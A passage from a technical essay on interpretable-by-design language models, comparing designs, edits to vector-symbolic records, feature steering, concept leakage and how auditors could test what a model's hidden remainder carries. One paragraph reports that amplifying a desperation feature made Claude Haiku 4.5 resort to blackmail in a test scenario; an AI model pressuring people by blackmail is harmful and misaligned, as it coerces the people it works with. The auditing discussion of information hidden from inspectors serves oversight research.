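| Design | Fixed by the makers | Learned | Largest scale | Cost | Evidence of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | list of labels, adding of concepts | concept vectors, detectors, all layers below | 8 billion weights | base model 11% below average of peers with more compute | activations listed with labels, accuracy uncertain |
| Weight-sparse transformer | share of zero weights | which weights survive, all meanings | tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | causal tests of circuits, new failures predicted in one task |
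| Dual-Stream Transformer | who writes where, how heads mix | all meanings | 29 million weights | 2.5% to 7.9% higher loss, plus about 3% for the split | none for single features |
| Prototype Transformer | number of channels, how they are read | prototypes and their meanings | 12 layers of width 512 | 14% higher perplexity | some edits work as labels predict |

The drops in performance are reported in different units, but they can be roughly converted into equivalent cuts in compute. In the fits by Madsen and colleagues, the loss of an ordinary next-word model is proportional to compute to the power of −0.06. By that rule, Kronecker mixing hurts performance about as much as cutting compute by a third, the Prototype Transformer about as much as halving it, and full separation of the heads about as much as dividing it by 3.5. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, since the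 rule comes from other data and other models, but they would still be far smaller than a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The designs that lose less performance also restrict the network's computation less. Steerling restricts only its last step and includes a way to bypass that restriction. The one time its makers removed the bypass, performance dropped sharply. The Dual-Stream and Prototype Transformers restrict the routes information can take through the network but not what information those routes carry. Weight sparsity restricts every matrix in the network, and is the only one of these designs that has let anyone predict new behaviour from the network's inner workings. Four designs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since no two used the same data or tests of legibility. But they provide no evidence that a whole network can be made readable with as little loss of performance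 as its last layer alone.

### How far this carries over to vector-symbolic codes

Steerling's concept module is the closest of these designs to a vector-symbolic code, because its weighted sum of concept vectors is a form of bundling. Recovering 32 symbols out of 33,732 with 99 per cent confidence would take about 3,850 dimensions under the capacity formula for random codes, and Steerling has 4,096. A random codebook would therefore have just enough room for Steerling's labelled concepts if the vector held nothing else. Adding the 128 unlabelled concepts would raise the requirement to about 21,000 dimensions. Steerling avoids this problem by listing its activations separately, and a system with a designed code could do the same.

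But the module has no binding, so we can't use it to estimate how roles affect performance. The best evidence on that still comes from the much smaller TP-Transformer, where binding slightly improved accuracy.

The results on weight sparsity may not carry over to designed codes at all. Most vector-symbolic codes spread each symbol over every coordinate, so reading one symbol takes thousands of weights, one for each coordinate, while a neuron in the sparsest models has only a handful. A network with a dense designed code would therefore need some other way to keep its circuits small. Sparse block codes, whose vectors are mostly zeros, should be easier to combine with sparse weights. However, a dense code would run well on ordinary hardware, so the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models is not an estimate of the extra compute it would need.

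Nobody has yet measured how much performance a large language model loses with a fixed codebook. Ganesan and colleagues' fixed tag vectors barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the loss could be small at the output. One could test this directly by training Steerling's module at 1.5 billion weights with random concept vectors that never change, and comparing it with the existing version. Doing the same in the middle of the network would be a better test of designed codes, because later layers would then have to compute with them.

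## Editing and auditing

A readable code would be worth some loss of capability if it let people correct a network's mistakes and check what information the network uses. In theory, a designed code makes small corrections very easy.

### Changing one field

The country record from earlier was

H = country ⊙ USA + currency ⊙ dollar + capital ⊙ Washington.

To change its currency to the euro, subtract the old pair and add the new one:

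H′ = H − currency ⊙ dollar + currency ⊙ euro.

The subtraction removes the old pair exactly, so H′ is identical to a record that contained the euro from the start. Asking for the capital now gives

capital ⊙ H′ = Washington + capital ⊙ country ⊙ USA + capital ⊙ currency ⊙ euro.

The edit replaced "dollar" with "euro" in the last term. When we ask for the capital, that term is random noise both before and after the edit, so with 10,000 coordinates "Washington" still scores 1, give or take 0.014. When we ask for the currency, "euro" now scores about 1 and "dollar" about 0.

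The editor has to read the old value first. Subtracting "peso" by mistake would produce a record in which "dollar" and "euro" both score 1 and "peso" scores −1. The method also works on nested records. If H sits in Mary's record under "home", the editor applies the shift ρ to the same change and then binds it to "home".

Systems that keep only the sign of each coordinate lose this exactness, because taking the sign "irreversibly blends the parts", as Bronzini and colleagues put it. Let S be the sign of H. Subtracting the old pair from S, adding the new pair and taking the sign again gives the new pair's sign at each coordinate where S agrees with the old pair, and leaves S unchanged everywhere else.

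The correct sign can depend on the other two pairs, which S no longer records separately. Suppose that at some coordinate S and the old pair are both +1 and the new pair is −1. If both other pairs are +1, the correct sign is still +1. If only one is +1, the correct sign is −1. The second case is twice as likely, so −1 is the better guess, but it is wrong a third of the time. Over the whole vector, the edit gets one coordinate in eight wrong, and no rule can do better without information about the other fields.

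| Symbol and role | Exact sum, edited | Signs, before the edit | Signs, edited | Signs, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dollar" as currency | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| "Euro" as currency | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Washington" as capital | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each edit of this kind halves the score of every field it should have left alone. After four edits, a field that none of them targeted scores about 0.03, no higher than the highest-scoring wrong symbol in a codebook of 1,000. The remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to decode all three fields and build a new record from them, but this deletes anything in the vector that the recipe doesn't list.

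### One state or lasting knowledge

Whether editing H changes a system's later answers depends on where the system stores the fact. If the edit replaces "dollar" with "euro", a program that stores H and uses it for every question about American money will then answer "euro". A network that writes a new record for each input has the fact in its weights, so it will write "dollar" again for the next sentence about American prices. Even in a stored record, changing the currency doesn't update related fields, so a "central bank" field would still contain the Federal Reserve.

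Steering a network by adding a vector to its activations doesn't change the weights, so it works only while someone keeps adding the vector. Steerling-8B is a partial exception, because its concept vectors are weights. Editing the vector for "currency" would permanently change the words that this concept promotes in every text. But the link from the United States to the dollar lies in the layers below, and the neuron studies described earlier suggest that such facts involve many neurons.

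### Steering along estimated directions

Steering uses the same arithmetic as the edit to H. Adding α times the direction wᵢ changes the reading of another feature j by α(wᵢ·wⱼ). These overlaps are random and about 0.01 in size in the record, but they can be much larger in a trained network, where related features may well have similar directions. The editor also has only an estimate of wᵢ. If the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction, adding a vector of length 10 along the estimate moves the activations by 9 along the true direction and by 4.4 at right angles to it.

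Negative overlaps also cause side effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted Steerling's concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their output vectors pointed partly away from the concept. A ReLU fixed this by limiting the subtraction to words that the concept promotes. Subtracting a symbol from a designed bundle raises some other scores for the same reason, but typically by only 0.01.

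A feature can also fit its description but have no effect on the behaviour in question. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, give an example with two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related words. The model answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one feature changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other leaves it unchanged. This second feature connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer to a question about the hex value of green.

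The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the rankings so that 0 means the right feature always came first and random guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts that activated each feature most strongly, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also had a list of the later features each candidate connects to, and to 0.355 with the promoted words as well.

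Ten groups is a small sample, and Goel and colleagues chose them to be hard, so the result doesn't show how often features in general fail to steer. But auditors are likely to meet such cases. When the researchers amplified each of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. A designed codebook would not solve this problem, because it lists what each vector stands for, not which later layers respond to it.

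### Steering with built-in concepts

Steerling should be easier to steer than an ordinary model because nobody has to estimate its concept vectors. At the model's last step, an edit is as exact as one in the record. Raising a concept's activation by 0.5 adds half of that concept's vector and changes each word's score by a known amount, as long as the remainder stays fixed. Recomputing the remainder would cancel the edit.

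The steering tests also added the concept's vector in earlier layers, where this guarantee doesn't apply. Madsen and colleagues had the model write 128-token passages for 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it was written.

| Version of Steerling-8B and method | Concept | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
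| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| After pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt did, but it produced much worse writing. In the earlier version, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, a problem the developers link to less frequent concepts.

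The further training covered 150 billion tokens. It included four short phases in which the developers injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing its typical words. These phases seem to explain little of the rise in the concept score. In a comparison on 10 billion tokens, the concept score was 1.208 without the phases and 1.244 with them. The phases improved writing quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139.

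Adding these phases barely changed the model's benchmark scores, so making it steerable did little harm. But those scores don't measure the damage steering does when someone uses it. The only evidence on that is the rating of writing quality, which would not show whether steering towards one concept also changes the facts the model states or how it treats related topics. Yordanov and colleagues report that edits to the Prototype Transformer barely raised its perplexity. Perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, though, so even severe damage to a few related topics would hardly change it.

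Bronzini and colleagues ran a preliminary steering test with a vector-symbolic codebook. They added a decoder to their probe that translates the symbol for a language back into the model's activations. To steer from French to Spanish, they removed the part of the activations that lay along the decoded French vector and added the decoded Spanish vector. Accuracy in producing the intended language averaged 64 per cent over all 56 ordered pairs of eight languages. It ranged from 20 to 96 per cent, and between Italian and Spanish it was 20 per cent in one direction and 88 per cent in the other.

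They report no measure of damage to other behaviour. In their one example, a French fragment about a place in Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol, so the subject seems to have changed along with the language. The test also used single symbols rather than records, so it did not cover the main advantage of a designed code. The role-filler edits to GPT-OSS described earlier, which succeeded 90 per cent of the time on average, come closer to changing one field while keeping the others.

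### What an inspector can check

With the codebook and the recipe, an inspector can decode a record, list its contents and compare them with the input. Some errors, such as "Washington" in the currency role, are obvious from the list alone. The earlier check for anything left over also works after taking the sign. If the inspector rebuilds a record of three pairs from the list, it should match the original at every coordinate, and if it does, the original contains nothing beyond the listed symbols.

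A record with three roles and 1,000 possible fillers for each can take a billion forms, so it can carry at most about 30 bits. An unrestricted vector of 10,000 signs could carry 10,000 bits.

The limit holds only if the recipe determines every coordinate. In a record of two pairs, such as those of the Hyperdimensional Probe, the pairs cancel to zero at about half the coordinates, which leaves those coordinates without a sign. If the recipe allows either sign there, a trained encoder with 10,000 coordinates could use about 5,000 bits for anything, and the record would still decode correctly. A published rule for breaking ties would remove this freedom.

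Trained encoders rarely produce perfect records, but a system could decode each record into its listed symbols, rebuild it from those symbols, and pass only the rebuilt version to later layers. Those layers would then depend only on the listed symbols, unless the network has a path around the record. The arithmetic hybrid built on Llama 3.1 has such a path, since half of the original activations bypass its symbols.

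Even then, the encoder may misuse its labels, as in the earlier example where it writes "dollar" for any currency. It could also learn to choose between two near-synonyms based on the user's gender. Later layers could then respond to gender, even though every record could be rebuilt perfectly.

### Labelled slots with unlabelled contents

Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict an answer from those concepts. Leakage occurs when the predicted concepts carry information about the answer that the true concept labels don't contain. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its activation might be 0.6 for men's sports and 0.8 for women's. Changing the activation would affect the output exactly as predicted, but the name would describe only part of what the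 activation represents.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and edit, and that models tend to leak more when they represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. One remedy, similar to clean-up, is to round every concept to present or absent. Rounding removes information hidden in the exact values, but not information hidden in which concepts the model marks as present.

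Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly affect accuracy, and even accurate concepts can leak. To detect it, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true labels don't.

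*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. One retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the examples, so they contain no information about the inputs or the answers. If the model still answers accurately, it must be using information that the labels don't contain. The other replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something besides the concepts' true values. The paper's design showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but an older one leaked strongly through the exact values of its activations.

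A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. A basic concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicts the answer directly from the image, without using its concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their leakage measure depended on which classifier they used, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

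*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats any unlabelled side channel as a direct route for leakage. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes a language model, CB-LLM, that uses adversarial training to limit leakage. One network is trained to predict the listed concepts from the unlabelled channel, while the model is trained to prevent this. The channel then carries less information about the listed concepts, but it can still carry information about unlisted properties, which may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

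Steerling has such side channels, and its labelled concepts could leak too. Partly to prevent this, its developers mixed correct labels into pretraining, but they reduced the share of correct labels to zero during further training because no labels are available in normal use. Once the share reached zero, nothing stopped training from making the labelled activations carry extra information. None of the four published measures of the concept module tests for leakage.

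### How large a remainder is too large

The size of a remainder is a poor guide to how much information it could hide. Suppose 1 per cent of the squared length of a three-pair record lies outside the code. That remainder could hold one extra symbol at 17 per cent of normal strength, which would score ten standard deviations above zero, or four extra symbols that would each score five. A later layer trained to detect those symbols could read them reliably, but an inspector without their vectors would see only noise.

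A more useful measure of a remainder is its effect on the output. In the earlier example, Steerling's concepts supplied 7 of the 8 points for "peso" and the remainder supplied 1, which is close to the model's average split. If "dollar" scores 7.5, with 7 from the concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, the concepts contribute equally to both words, so the remainder determines which scores higher. If the concepts gave "dollar" only 3, "peso" would score higher with or without the remainder.

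So no single percentage marks the point where an audit becomes uninformative. The average share can also change for reasons unrelated to readability. In a smaller model, compressing the unlabelled concept vectors lowered the concepts' share from about 0.90 to 0.80 without reducing the model's capability.

A better measure would be how often the model's first choice changes after leaving out the remainder at the last step. Since Steerling's scores are exact sums, anyone with the weights could calculate this without retraining the model. An auditor who can interpret only the labelled concepts should leave out the unlabelled ones as well. If the first choice often changed, the labelled concepts would not be enough to explain the model's decisions.

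For a specific concern, such as whether a model that screens job applications uses gender, swapping remainders would be more informative. An auditor could take two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and swap their remainders while keeping the labelled activations fixed. If the decision changed, the model would be using information about gender in the remainder. The auditor would also have to swap the labelled activations while keeping the remainders fixed, since the exact values of those activations could leak gender. Training a classifier to predict gender from the remainder is a useful extra check, but it has the usual limits of a probe and can't replace the swaps.

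The auditor could then limit the share of decisions that may change when remainders are swapped to, say, one in 1,000. If about 3,000 randomly chosen swaps changed no decisions, that would support the limit with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the kinds of application in the sample. A remainder that affects decisions only when a rare phrase appears would probably pass the test. Removing the remainder altogether would prevent it from affecting decisions, but would also greatly reduce the network's capability, as described earlier.
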